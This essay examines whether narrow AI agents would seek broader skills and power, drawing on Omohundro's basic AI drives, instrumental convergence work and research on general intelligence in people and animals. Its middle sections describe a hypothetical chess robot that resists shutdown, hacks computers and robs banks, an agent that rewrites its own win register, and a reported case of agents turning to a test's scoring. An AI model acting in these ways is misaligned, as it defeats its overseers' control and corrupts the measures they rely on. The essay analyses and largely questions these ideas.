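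Even with a perfect description, a general method can be too slow, because a hundred true-or-false facts allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ situations. Specialised heuristics help, and *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a way to have a language model write them. The model writes several candidate heuristics for a domain as Python code. The researchers test these on training problems, keep the best one and use it on new problems from the same domain.

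The resulting heuristics did better than a leading domain-independent heuristic in most of the test domains. The researchers used them in Pyperplan, a planner written for teaching. With heuristics from the language model DeepSeek R1, Pyperplan outperformed Fast Downward with its commonly used heuristics, even though Fast Downward is a leading planner with much more efficient code. Pyperplan was also competitive with the best method that learns heuristics by training on each domain.

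This result supports a mixture of the two hypotheses. The search procedure stayed the same in every domain, but it worked better with a narrow heuristic than with a general one, and a single general system wrote all the narrow heuristics. This resembles the ensemble whose agent builds specialists as needed. The result is a weak test of unfamiliar domains, because standard planning problems have been public for years and DeepSeek R1 may have learned about them in training. The language model also wrote only the heuristics, so the planner still relied on someone else's description of what each action does.

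### A threshold or accumulated knowledge

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis describes general intelligence as, among other things, a "heuristics generator", a part of the mind that quickly finds guidelines for doing well in a new environment, without much trial and error. His example is a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses, rereads the rules and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects her to win easily. She can see at once that the centre is a good square, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and a side square on two. Counting lines is itself a relaxation, since it ignores the opponent.

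Ruthenis thinks that a mind either has this ability or lacks it, just as a computer either is or isn't Turing-complete. He thinks the ability is worth having only above a threshold of complexity, when the agent has an elaborate world model and a large stock of heuristics. A narrow routine is more efficient for a simple problem, so he wouldn't expect the small neural networks of the 1990s to have developed anything more general. This would explain why so many successful systems are narrow.

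A critic in the comments replied that if there is such a threshold, it is very low. A computer with only one kind of instruction can be Turing-complete, but someone still has to find useful programs for it. Similarly, trial and error, planning with a model and the scientific method are simple strategies that apply almost everywhere, but none of them makes an agent competent without further work. On this view, most competence consists of accumulated concepts, facts and heuristics about particular subjects, and people surpass other animals because language and culture let them pool what they learn.

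The two also disagreed about the history of AI. Ruthenis argued that if general intelligence didn't need a mass of complicated data, researchers would have produced it last century by writing rules by hand. The critic answered that hand-written AI did work, citing successes such as planning algorithms, proof assistants and constraint solvers. Domain-independent planners support the critic's claim that a general strategy can be simple. They also fit Ruthenis's claim, which the critic had no reason to deny, that such a strategy achieves little without a rich model of the world.

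Ruthenis and the critic still disagreed about whether people have an additional ability to plan with ideas they have never tried out. Ruthenis argued that an animal learns what a new fruit is and whether it is good by eating it, whereas a person can hear a description of a game and start working out how to win. The critic replied that nobody can describe a game to an animal that has no language, so its failure to learn in this way is weak evidence about its ability to plan. Ruthenis asked why only humans had developed such a rich culture if other species plan in the same way. He has a point, but small advantages in memory, imitation or vocal control might also have started that development. Both accepted that their arguments couldn't settle the question.

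A threshold needn't produce a sudden jump, either. Another commenter compared general intelligence to a chain reaction. If each useful idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, a single idea eventually produces

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

ideas in total, including itself. That makes 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 the total has no limit. There is a sharp threshold in this model, but an agent approaching it would already be improving quickly.

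### The cost of flexibility

Even if a general planning method is available, an agent may do better without it most of the time. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI writer Beren considers an agent with three separate parts: a world model, a planner and a reward function that ranks outcomes. Anyone can replace the reward function and get an agent that pursues a different goal equally well. (The title refers to this ability to change goals while running, and not to Bostrom's thesis about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible.)

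An agent that plans for whatever goal it is given has to plan afresh at every step, which takes a lot of computing. It also has to learn and store facts that don't matter to its present goal, in case they matter to a later one. The alternative is to train a policy, a rule that maps situations directly to actions. Most of the computing is then done in advance, but the policy may be useless if the goal changes. AlphaZero uses both approaches, with a network that provides a policy and a search that plans.

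Whether planning or a trained policy takes less computing depends on how often the goal changes. Suppose planning takes 1,000 units of computing per use, while a policy takes 1,000,000 units to train and 1 unit per use. The policy takes less computing in total after about 1,001 uses. If the goal changes every 100 uses, and each new goal requires a new policy, planning takes 100,000 units per goal and a policy takes 1,000,100.

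Beren attributes this trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it holds without that disputed basis, because storing unused facts and comparing unused plans takes resources in any world. He does not settle how steeply the resources needed rise with breadth, which determines whether the future holds a few general systems or many small specialists. One commenter observed that large language models are an intermediate case. They answer without a separate planner, yet a user can give them almost any goal a person might plausibly have, because their training text covers so many.

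People may rely on ready-made policies more than they realise. On a more radical view than Beren's, human long-term planning is a collection of habits that people copy from one another, rather than a general method. For example, a student nearing the end of school may start comparing universities because everyone around her does, even though she seems to be working backwards from her goals for the next 40 years. It would be very hard to learn this habit from its results, which arrive years later and have many other causes. Cultures could have kept the habits that happened to serve people's goals, making those who copied them look like careful planners.

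The evidence for this view is mostly introspection, which is a poor guide to how the brain works. The view also doesn't easily explain how people plan for new problems. Nobody can copy a ready-made plan for housing 13 particular people in two days, although someone could copy the habits of making a list and phoning around. The view is also compatible with a powerful general ability to learn, because a person could be good at learning almost anything and still plan well only in the kinds of situation for which her society has already worked out a procedure.

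## Whether a narrow agent would have reason to broaden its skills

A narrow agent might have a reason to broaden its skills, because better prediction and planning help with nearly any goal. An agent capable enough to notice this would try to improve at both, and might end up with skills far outside its original domain. If so, today's narrow systems may be narrow only because they are too weak to improve themselves.

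This argument can conflate two claims. The first, that every goal calls for some skill at prediction, is plausible. The second, that every goal calls for the same broad skill at prediction, doesn't follow from the first and is much less plausible. Bostrom's sand counter, for example, has no obvious use for the pi calculator's forecasts of disk failures.

If the compact hypothesis is true, the two claims differ less, because a single method would improve both agents' forecasts. Even then, the sand counter would have reason to acquire the method only if it improved tide forecasts with fewer resources than a book of tide tables would.

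### Omohundro's chess computer

The best-known argument that a narrow agent would have reason to broaden its skills is about a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that, unless it is designed very carefully, such a robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot that scores possible futures by how many games it wins against good players, and picks the plan with the highest expected score. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so plans that prevent this score higher. It would play better with more computing power, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has reason to get both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks, since its score doesn't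 penalize these methods. It also has reason to make its search more efficient, because it makes an improvement once and benefits in every later game.

To carry out these plans, the robot would have to understand electricity, computer security, banks and the intentions of the person reaching for the plug. A goal that concerns only chess can therefore make skills in many other domains useful. This is the best argument for broadening, and it holds even if there is no single broad skill.

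But Omohundro's robot can already plan outside chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. He says it doesn't matter whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, but he assumes it has at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions. Although the robot's goal is narrow, its model of the world includes plugs, banks and people. The example therefore shows what an agent with a broad model would do for a narrow goal, but not how an agent with a narrow model would acquire a broad one.

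### Why a chess program cannot value computing power

An ordinary chess program has a much smaller model. Its states are board positions and its actions are legal moves. If *V*(*s*) is the value of position *s* to the player whose turn it is, then before the end of the game

*V*(*s*) = the highest value of −*V*(*s* after *m*), over all legal moves *m*.

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A real program searches only some of the moves and estimates the rest, but it still compares only board positions.

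To decide whether a faster processor was worth having, the program would have to compare *V*(*s*, fast processor) with *V*(*s*, slow processor). It can't, because *V* depends only on the position, and the same position on a laptop and on a supercomputer is a single state with a single value. The program therefore can't assign computing power any value, not even zero. A faster processor would make the program stronger, which gives its operators a reason to buy one, but nothing in the program's calculations represents that reason.

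*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so a chess program by definition cannot pursue its goal outside chess. The post adds that it begs the question to suppose the designers included actions beyond the board, since nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can already identify and kill people is taught chess and then kills its opponent.

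The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs. It is less convincing about agents in general, because an agent's search space can include slightly more than chess moves without including everything a military drone can do. An agent with even a few actions that affect the outside world might be able to use them to gain more.

### Three conditions for broadening

Suppose a programmer extends the chess program so that its state includes the processor's speed as well as the position, and lets it order a faster processor between games. If its model also predicts that it will win more games on a faster processor, it can assign a value to getting one. The program then has actions with effects outside chess, a model that represents those effects, and a goal that they help or hinder. It needs all three to have, and act on, a reason to broaden its skills.

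A program that can only make chess moves could predict that a faster processor would help, but it could not directly get one. It may still be able to influence the people who see its moves. If it modelled its operators, it might play spectacularly to get them to buy it better equipment. Restricting an agent to chess moves therefore limits its effects only if its model of the world is limited too.

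Without the model, the program might have an order button but be unable to predict what it does, so it would have no reason to press it. If it sometimes pressed the button at random and kept records, it might still notice that more wins followed. But the new processor might take weeks to arrive, with hundreds of other events in between. An agent that had to discover the use of money by trial and error would have an even harder time than MuZero had in Montezuma's Revenge.

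The goal matters because some goals leave little room for improvement. A program that aims never to lose at noughts and crosses, and already plays perfectly, gains nothing from a faster processor. But a limited goal can still lead to open-ended plans. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if doing so has no downside and it has no better use for the resources. An agent with a broad enough model of the world can find at least a very small chance that almost any resource would help with almost any goal.

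The wording of a goal can also change which skills are useful. In Omohundro's talk, the robot has an internal register that counts its wins. Changing the register doesn't help if the robot's goal is to win actual games. But if its goal is to maximize the number in the register, the best plan is to write a bigger number there, so it would have reason to learn about its own memory and no further reason to learn chess.

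An agent that meets the conditions has a reason to broaden its skills, but it may not recognise that reason. Bostrom writes that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would be useful to them. The narrower an agent's model is, the less able the agent is to see why it needs a wider one. A chess agent, for example, would need some knowledge of banking to work out that such knowledge would help it win.

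A single ability outside its specialty might be enough to give a narrow agent reason to learn others. A program that can buy processors may run out of money, which gives it a reason to learn how to earn some, and earning money may require learning about customers. But at each step the program needs a learning method that works on the new subject. If it can learn only by adjusting a network from the results of chess games, it can't learn subjects other than chess.

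### When broadening is worth its cost

An agent that meets all the conditions may still do better by staying as it is. Suppose that learning to buy and install faster processors costs the chess robot ten wins, because it has to miss some games, and afterwards gives it an extra 0.05 wins per game. After *N* more games, its net gain is

0.05*N* − 10.

The robot gains from changing its processor only if it will play more than 200 further games, so it should not make the change if it will play only 150.

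If the robot is unsure the attempt will work, it needs more games to make up the wins it loses by trying. With a 50% chance of success and ten wins lost either way, it needs 400 games to break even on average. The robot's expected lifetime matters too. Suppose the attempt is certain to work, but there is a 1% chance after each game that the robot's operators will retire it. It can then expect to play about 100 more games and win back only five of the ten lost wins. Broadening gives an expected net gain only if the chance of retirement after each game is below 0.5%.

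The robot also risks changing its goal by accident. Omohundro calls self-modification a sensitive action because a subtle change to an agent's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Suppose the robot now wins half its games and would win 55% after broadening, but broadening has a 5% chance of making it lose interest in chess. It could then expect 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5225 wins per game, a gain of 0.0225, and would need about 445 games to recover the ten wins. If the risk were above about 9%, broadening would lower its expected wins per game.

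Acquiring a skill is different from acquiring a goal. Omohundro says that a chess robot would resist being made to value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. It would not object to learning draughts if that improved its chess.

Bostrom's account of the value of information helps show which skills an agent would choose. In standard models, information is worth the difference between the results an agent can expect with it and without it, so information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. He applies similar reasoning to inconsistent beliefs. An agent with inconsistent probabilities could accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but if no one ever offers it such bets, it may lose little by leaving the inconsistency in place.

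The chess robot might thus become broader without becoming general, learning about processors, electricity and money but not about birdsong or medieval law. If one learning method made all these subjects easy to learn, the robot might acquire that method and be able to learn about birdsong too, whether or not it ever did. If each subject needed a separate specialist, the robot would add only the specialists whose benefits outweighed the resources they required.

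### When an agent's goal is unknown

The calculation for the chess robot assumes that its goal is to win games. The claim that almost any goal would favour broadening is harder to assess, because it covers goals that nobody has specified. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what would be rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

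In another of Gallow's examples, a superintelligent agent called Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving her mind first would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Some people reply that learning would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's costs are low is assuming something about her desires.

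He then asks what we should expect Sia to choose if we know nothing about her desires. He assigns each possible future a random value, so that no future is likely to be better than another and the value of one gives no information about the value of the rest. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected value. If she makes a single choice between two actions with different expected results, such as learning a new subject and carrying on with her work, she is equally likely to prefer either.

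With three or more actions, the odds can differ. If the random values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to

√(Σ *pᵢ*²),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the action leads to future *i*. This is 1 for an action with a certain result and 0.5 for an action with four equally likely results. An average of four random values is less likely to be very high than a single random value is, and the best action tends to be one with a very high value. So Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of her choosing each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

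This counts slightly against broadening, because an agent may not know what it will decide after improving its mind. Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, but he does find biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. New skills might allow more choices. However, he warns that having more choices isn't the same as having more power or resources, though the two may coincide in a particular decision.

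Gallow's result is a good reply to anyone who infers, without knowing an agent's goal, that it will broaden its skills. It is a weaker reply to Omohundro's example. An agent with random desires can value or disvalue anything, including the act of learning itself, so in half of cases it would prefer not to learn even when learning has no practical disadvantage. The chess robot cares only about wins, so whether it has reason to learn depends only on whether learning would bring more of them. Gallow also accepts as fair the concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have some other randomly chosen desire.

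Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He counts information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. His agents choose among branches of a decision tree, and each branch is worth as much as the best prospect still available on it. So a branch that offers every prospect another does, and more, is at least as good, whatever the agent's goal.

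Suppose an agent can learn to read maps, which would let it reach an island or a mountain, or learn to read contracts, which would let it buy a house or a boat. If nothing is known about its goal, neither skill is the better choice. A course that taught both, with no added drawbacks, would be at least as good as either for every goal. But a course in both may take longer. If the agent wants to reach the island today and has time only for the map course, the longer course would teach it more but make it miss its goal. Similarly, Sia can't deliver the milk at once if she stops to study.

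Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. So in many situations, knowing that power is useful won't help predict what the agent will do without some knowledge of its final goals. He concludes that the idea of convergence has some truth but may be of limited use in prediction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that the leading defences of convergence don't support a version strong enough to show that AI systems are likely to seek power and disempower humanity.

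Tarsney argues that convergence better predicts the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom describes a similar special case, and expects that an agent with fairly unbounded goals would place a very high value on improving its mind if it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. Both cases concern agents already close to enormous influence over the world, so they provide little reason to expect a chess program or a weather model to start broadening its skills.

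### Frames and Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use the chess computer to argue that people who fear superintelligent AI rely on two different kinds of intelligence. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is true of general intelligence and the second of instrumental intelligence, by which they mean the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without questioning it.

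Müller and Cannon then try to make both premises true of one kind of intelligence. If the AI has only instrumental intelligence, they see no reason why it should threaten anyone outside its domain. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are far better than people at board games but have no knowledge of the rest of the world. If the AI has general intelligence, it can think about anything people can think about, including whether its own goal is worth pursuing. People sometimes change their goals after such reflection, so Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence wouldn't do the same.

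They explain the difference between the two kinds of intelligence using frames. A frame is the set of facts and actions that an agent treats as relevant to its problem. The term comes from the frame problem in AI, which in its most general form is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. A chess program's frame is the board and the rules. A person playing chess with a small child can leave that frame, decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She can also stop playing because something more important has come up.

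Müller and Cannon compare an ordinary soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and she may decide to withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that calling both of them problem-solvers obscures the difference between doing well within one frame and moving among many.

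They also imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at Go. They list thoughts it would need to become dangerous, and thoughts it would apparently have to lack to keep that goal. Here are some of them, shortened.

| Thoughts it would supposedly have | Thoughts it would supposedly lack |
|---|---|
| I can rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing better. |
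| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals. | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

Müller and Cannon say that the line between what the system can and can't consider looks arbitrary. They ask why a system that can identify bribery as relevant to Go couldn't also identify reflection on its goals as relevant. They allow that there may be a continuum from purely instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection, and possibly a way to design a system in between. They also accept that a powerful instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

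Their account of narrow systems is convincing, and it agrees with the three conditions for broadening. AlphaGo can't consider bribery because it has no action for paying anyone and no representation of money. Greater skill at Go would not supply these, so someone or something else would have to add them to turn AlphaGo into AlphaGo+++.

Their account of wide systems is weaker, because in most of their examples the agent changes only its means. The general gives up a battle to win the war, which was her goal from the start. The adult gives up winning because she cares more about the child's enjoyment. Each leaves a frame without changing what she ultimately wants. These examples show that a wide agent can revise its intermediate goals, and Omohundro's chess robot would have to do that too.

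A further difficulty is that the theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable environment, so its frame could hardly be wider, yet Müller and Cannon themselves agree that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their rewards. AIXI is weak evidence about what engineers will build, but it suggests that considering a wide range of facts and being able to change one's final goal are different abilities.

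### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician, argues that both premises can be about instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since by definition it can do everything people can do with their minds. He thinks it might sometimes do so but would rarely change its goal as a result.

The agent needs some standard for deciding whether to replace its goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips evaluates whether to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would lead to. In most situations, keeping its present goal would lead to more.

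Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with any paperclips the captor finds. The captor offers to make and preserve 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. The captive still judges its options by the number of paperclips, and it agrees because giving up its goal will result in more of them.

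He answers the question about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing thoughts an agent can consider from thoughts it can also conclude are true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Likewise, AlphaGo+++ could consider whether killing all humans is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing them would not be bad if the number of wins stayed the same. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the system could agree that killing them is bad but have no reason to care.

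This reply fails if some moral truths are objective, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them has to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out. He admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes an agent with a stable final goal, and such agents might be impossible if all three were true.

Philosophers also disagree about whether rational agents would preserve their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by Philosophical Studies, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. Gallow, by contrast, finds that it biases agents towards keeping their desires. If the timing paper is right, a wide agent could drop its goal without being irrational, but that wouldn't make it likely to choose a more ethical one.

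Häggström is therefore probably right that a wide agent can keep a narrow goal, unless the moral claims he doubts are true. But this doesn't explain how a narrow agent becomes wide. He assumes that AlphaGo+++ is superintelligent, and concludes from this that it can consider anything people can. The real AlphaGo can't consider whether killing people is bad, whether bribery would work, or whether the moon is made of cheese.

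His claim that all intelligence is instrumental doesn't fill the gap either. He says he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve one goal or another. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that every aspect serves a particular agent's goal. Knowing when a river will flood helps a farmer but not a Go program on a computer far from any river. And even when a skill would be useful to an agent, its usefulness doesn't give the agent a way to acquire it.

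General systems can go beyond the task people set for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents working on a bounded cybersecurity test had turned their attention to how the test was scored. But these agents ran on models that were already general, so they could represent the scoring system from the start. A chess program would have had to acquire that ability first.

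## Whether abilities go together in people, animals and AI systems

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at picturing a shape from another side. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it repeatedly. If forecasting and planning fit the pattern, a person who is good at them is probably good at much else. The pattern might hold for minds in general or only for people.

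### The general factor

Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. Suppose a large group takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and shapes, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.6. If each test's scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, the total variance is 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this total as possible. Here it gives the three tests equal weight and captures

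1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2,

which is 73% of the total. Two smaller components capture 0.4 each. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*.

Even if three tests had no correlation at all, the first component would account for 33% of the variance, so a percentage means little without the number of tests. A related method, factor analysis, separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. If three tests all correlate at 0.6 with one another, each has a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with the common factor. That factor accounts for 60% of the variance, whereas the first component accounts for 73%.

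Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that *g*, the general factor of intelligence, typically explains around 40% of the variation in people's test scores, and that it predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities do on their own.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a general factor describes a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. If a thousand people could all do every test equally well, each would be a generalist, but their scores would show no correlations because they would not vary. A hundred chess programs of varying strength would probably show a large general factor on tests of openings, endgames and fast play, even though they could only play chess.

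### Correlation without a common ability

The obvious explanation of *g* is a single ability that every test draws on. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise without one. Imagine that the mind contains 1,000 independent processes, so that a person's strength in one gives no clue to her strength in another. Each test draws on a random 600 of them, and her score is the sum of their strengths. Any two tests then share about 60% of their 600 processes, or 360, and the correlation between them is

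360 ÷ 600 = 0.6.

The first component explains 73% of the variance in scores on three such tests, just as it would if the tests measured a single ability. But with enough tests, probably no process contributes to all of them. The chance that a given process contributes to all 20 tests in a set of 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. A child with a good memory learns words quickly, for instance, and knowing more words gives her better ways to remember things. Burkart and colleagues credit this model to van der Maas and others. In a simple version, *a* and *b* are two unrelated talents that a child starts with, and *x* and *y* are the adult abilities that develop from them:

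*x* = *a* + *y*/3 and *y* = *b* + *x*/3.

Solving these gives *x* = (9*a* + 3*b*)/8 and *y* = (3*a* + 9*b*)/8. If *a* and *b* vary equally among children, *x* and *y* correlate at exactly 0.6, although the talents behind them don't correlate.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third explanation, process overlap theory. In this theory, each test needs some processes specific to its subject and some that most tests need, such as working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The shared processes act as a bottleneck, because strength in a specific process can't make up for weakness in a shared one. Suppose someone's working memory is good enough for half the questions on any test, and her verbal and spatial skills are each good enough for 80% of the questions on their own test. If these limits are independent, she gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% on both tests. If her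 working memory were good enough for 90% of the questions, she would get 72% on both. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and *g*, which fits this theory well but also fits the idea of a single ability.

The explanations have different consequences for machines. If *g* is one ability, a machine that forecasts as well as a good human forecaster probably has most of what it needs for other tasks. In Thomson's model, a machine with only the 600 processes that forecasting uses would be fairly good at some other tasks and poor at the rest. Under mutualism, a machine whose parts didn't help one another develop might have very uneven abilities. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, but experiments that train one ability and test another can help.

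### Forecasting and planning in people

Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* claims that IQ skills are "quite different" from prediction and planning. Its only evidence is autistic savants, people with an extraordinary talent such as calculating dates or drawing from memory. Savants show that a person can have one outstanding ability without the rest. But many have average or low IQs, so they are poor evidence that a high IQ can exist without skill at prediction.

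Much better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a United States intelligence research agency ran from 2011. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers. The 199 questions included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a certain date and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt.

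The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Lower scores are better. Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who always gave all outcomes equal probability.

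Before the tournament, the volunteers took several tests, including a short form of Raven's matrices, a set of puzzles about patterns of shapes. Raven's matrices are a common measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. The table shows how strongly this and other measures correlated with forecasting accuracy, with signs reversed so that a positive number means higher values went with better forecasts.

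| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 |
| Cognitive reflection (resisting an obvious wrong answer) | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge, second year's test | 0.20 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

Fluid intelligence therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.23² = 0.053). How often people revised their forecasts accounted for far more. The figure for fluid intelligence is too low for two reasons. First, both measures contain random error, and the standard correction for it raises the correlation to about 0.29. Second, the volunteers were unusually able. All had degrees, and their average cognitive reflection score was close to that of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Correlations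 tend to be weaker in groups whose scores vary less. If scores on Raven's matrices were 1.5 times as spread out in the general population, the corrected correlation there might be about 0.4.

The link with intelligence also weakened with practice, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had suggested in advance that such a decline would show practice reducing the advantage of more intelligent people, at least within an able group. If so, general ability matters less as people become familiar with a domain.

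Fodor is right that reasoning tests and forecasting measure different things, but "quite different" is too strong. Among these volunteers, scores on Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.38 with scores on cognitive reflection, another reasoning test, and the correlation between Raven's scores and forecasting was more than half as large.

The tournament also provides a partial test of whether skill at prediction carries over from one subject to another. When Mellers and colleagues grouped the questions by region of the world, people who forecast one region well tended to forecast others well, and a single factor accounted for much of the variation. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions also remained, on average, more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years.

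Some of this consistency may come from effort. Someone who checks the news and revises her forecasts about Greece probably does the same for North Korea. But this kind of effort can't explain all of it, because intelligence, knowledge and training still predicted the accuracy of each person's first forecast on a question. All the questions were about politics and economics, so the results don't show whether good political forecasters would also forecast weather or football well.

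There is less evidence about planning. *Measuring Fluid Intelligence in Healthy Older Adults* reports that fluid intelligence was associated with working memory, flexibility and creativity, but not with planning. That supports Fodor, as does Porteus's finding that brain operations lowered maze scores but not verbal ones. But failing to find an association in one sample of older people isn't strong evidence that none exists. Burkart and colleagues quote a widely accepted definition of intelligence that includes planning. If planning tests had little connection with IQ, psychologists would have reason to doubt that IQ tests measure everything in that definition.

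### Mice, birds and apes

Tests on animals can show whether the positive manifold depends on language or schooling. In the standard set of tests, mice learn to associate a signal with danger, avoid a shock, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart and swim to a hidden platform. According to Burkart and colleagues, a general factor usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in such tests. Mice that score high on this factor also tend to have better working memory and attention, and to do better in tests of reasoning, such as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar object signifies.

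The results for other species are mixed. The table lists some of the studies in the review. The last column gives the highest average correlation between tasks that each percentage allows, calculated with the formula for the first component.

| Animals | Tasks | First component | Highest average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| 21 bowerbirds | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |
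| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% | 0.33 |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |

The bird studies are weak evidence because they are so small. With six unrelated tasks and only 11 or 16 birds, chance alone would usually produce a first component that explains about 30% or more of the variance. The macaques' factor declined with age and the sample included very old animals, so the factor might reflect aging across the whole brain, which could lower scores on different tasks together.

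Studies of chimpanzees have had conflicting results. One team gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children a wide range of tasks involving space, quantities, causes and other individuals' behaviour, and found no single general factor in either group. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees most of the same tasks and did find one, with similar results when it retested 86 of them two years later. Either two-year-olds lack the general factor that appears in older people, or the first team's tasks were poorly suited to finding it and may have missed one in the chimpanzees too. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the social tasks were part of the problem, because human intelligence tests don't usually include any.

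Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals and argue that methods such as principal component analysis can produce spurious results when misapplied.

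Burkart and colleagues' 30% to 40% and Poirier and colleagues' correlation of 0.185 are nearly the same result. If six tasks all correlate with one another at 0.185, the first component explains (1 + 5 × 0.185) ÷ 6, or 32%, of the variance. Researchers give animals only a few tasks, which raises this percentage and makes it look closer to the human figure than it should. If people took ten tests, a first component of 40% would correspond to an average correlation of 0.33. By that comparison, animals' abilities go together a little more than half as strongly as people's. The true difference could be smaller, because an animal may do badly on a task when it is frightened or not hungry, and such random variation weakens correlations.

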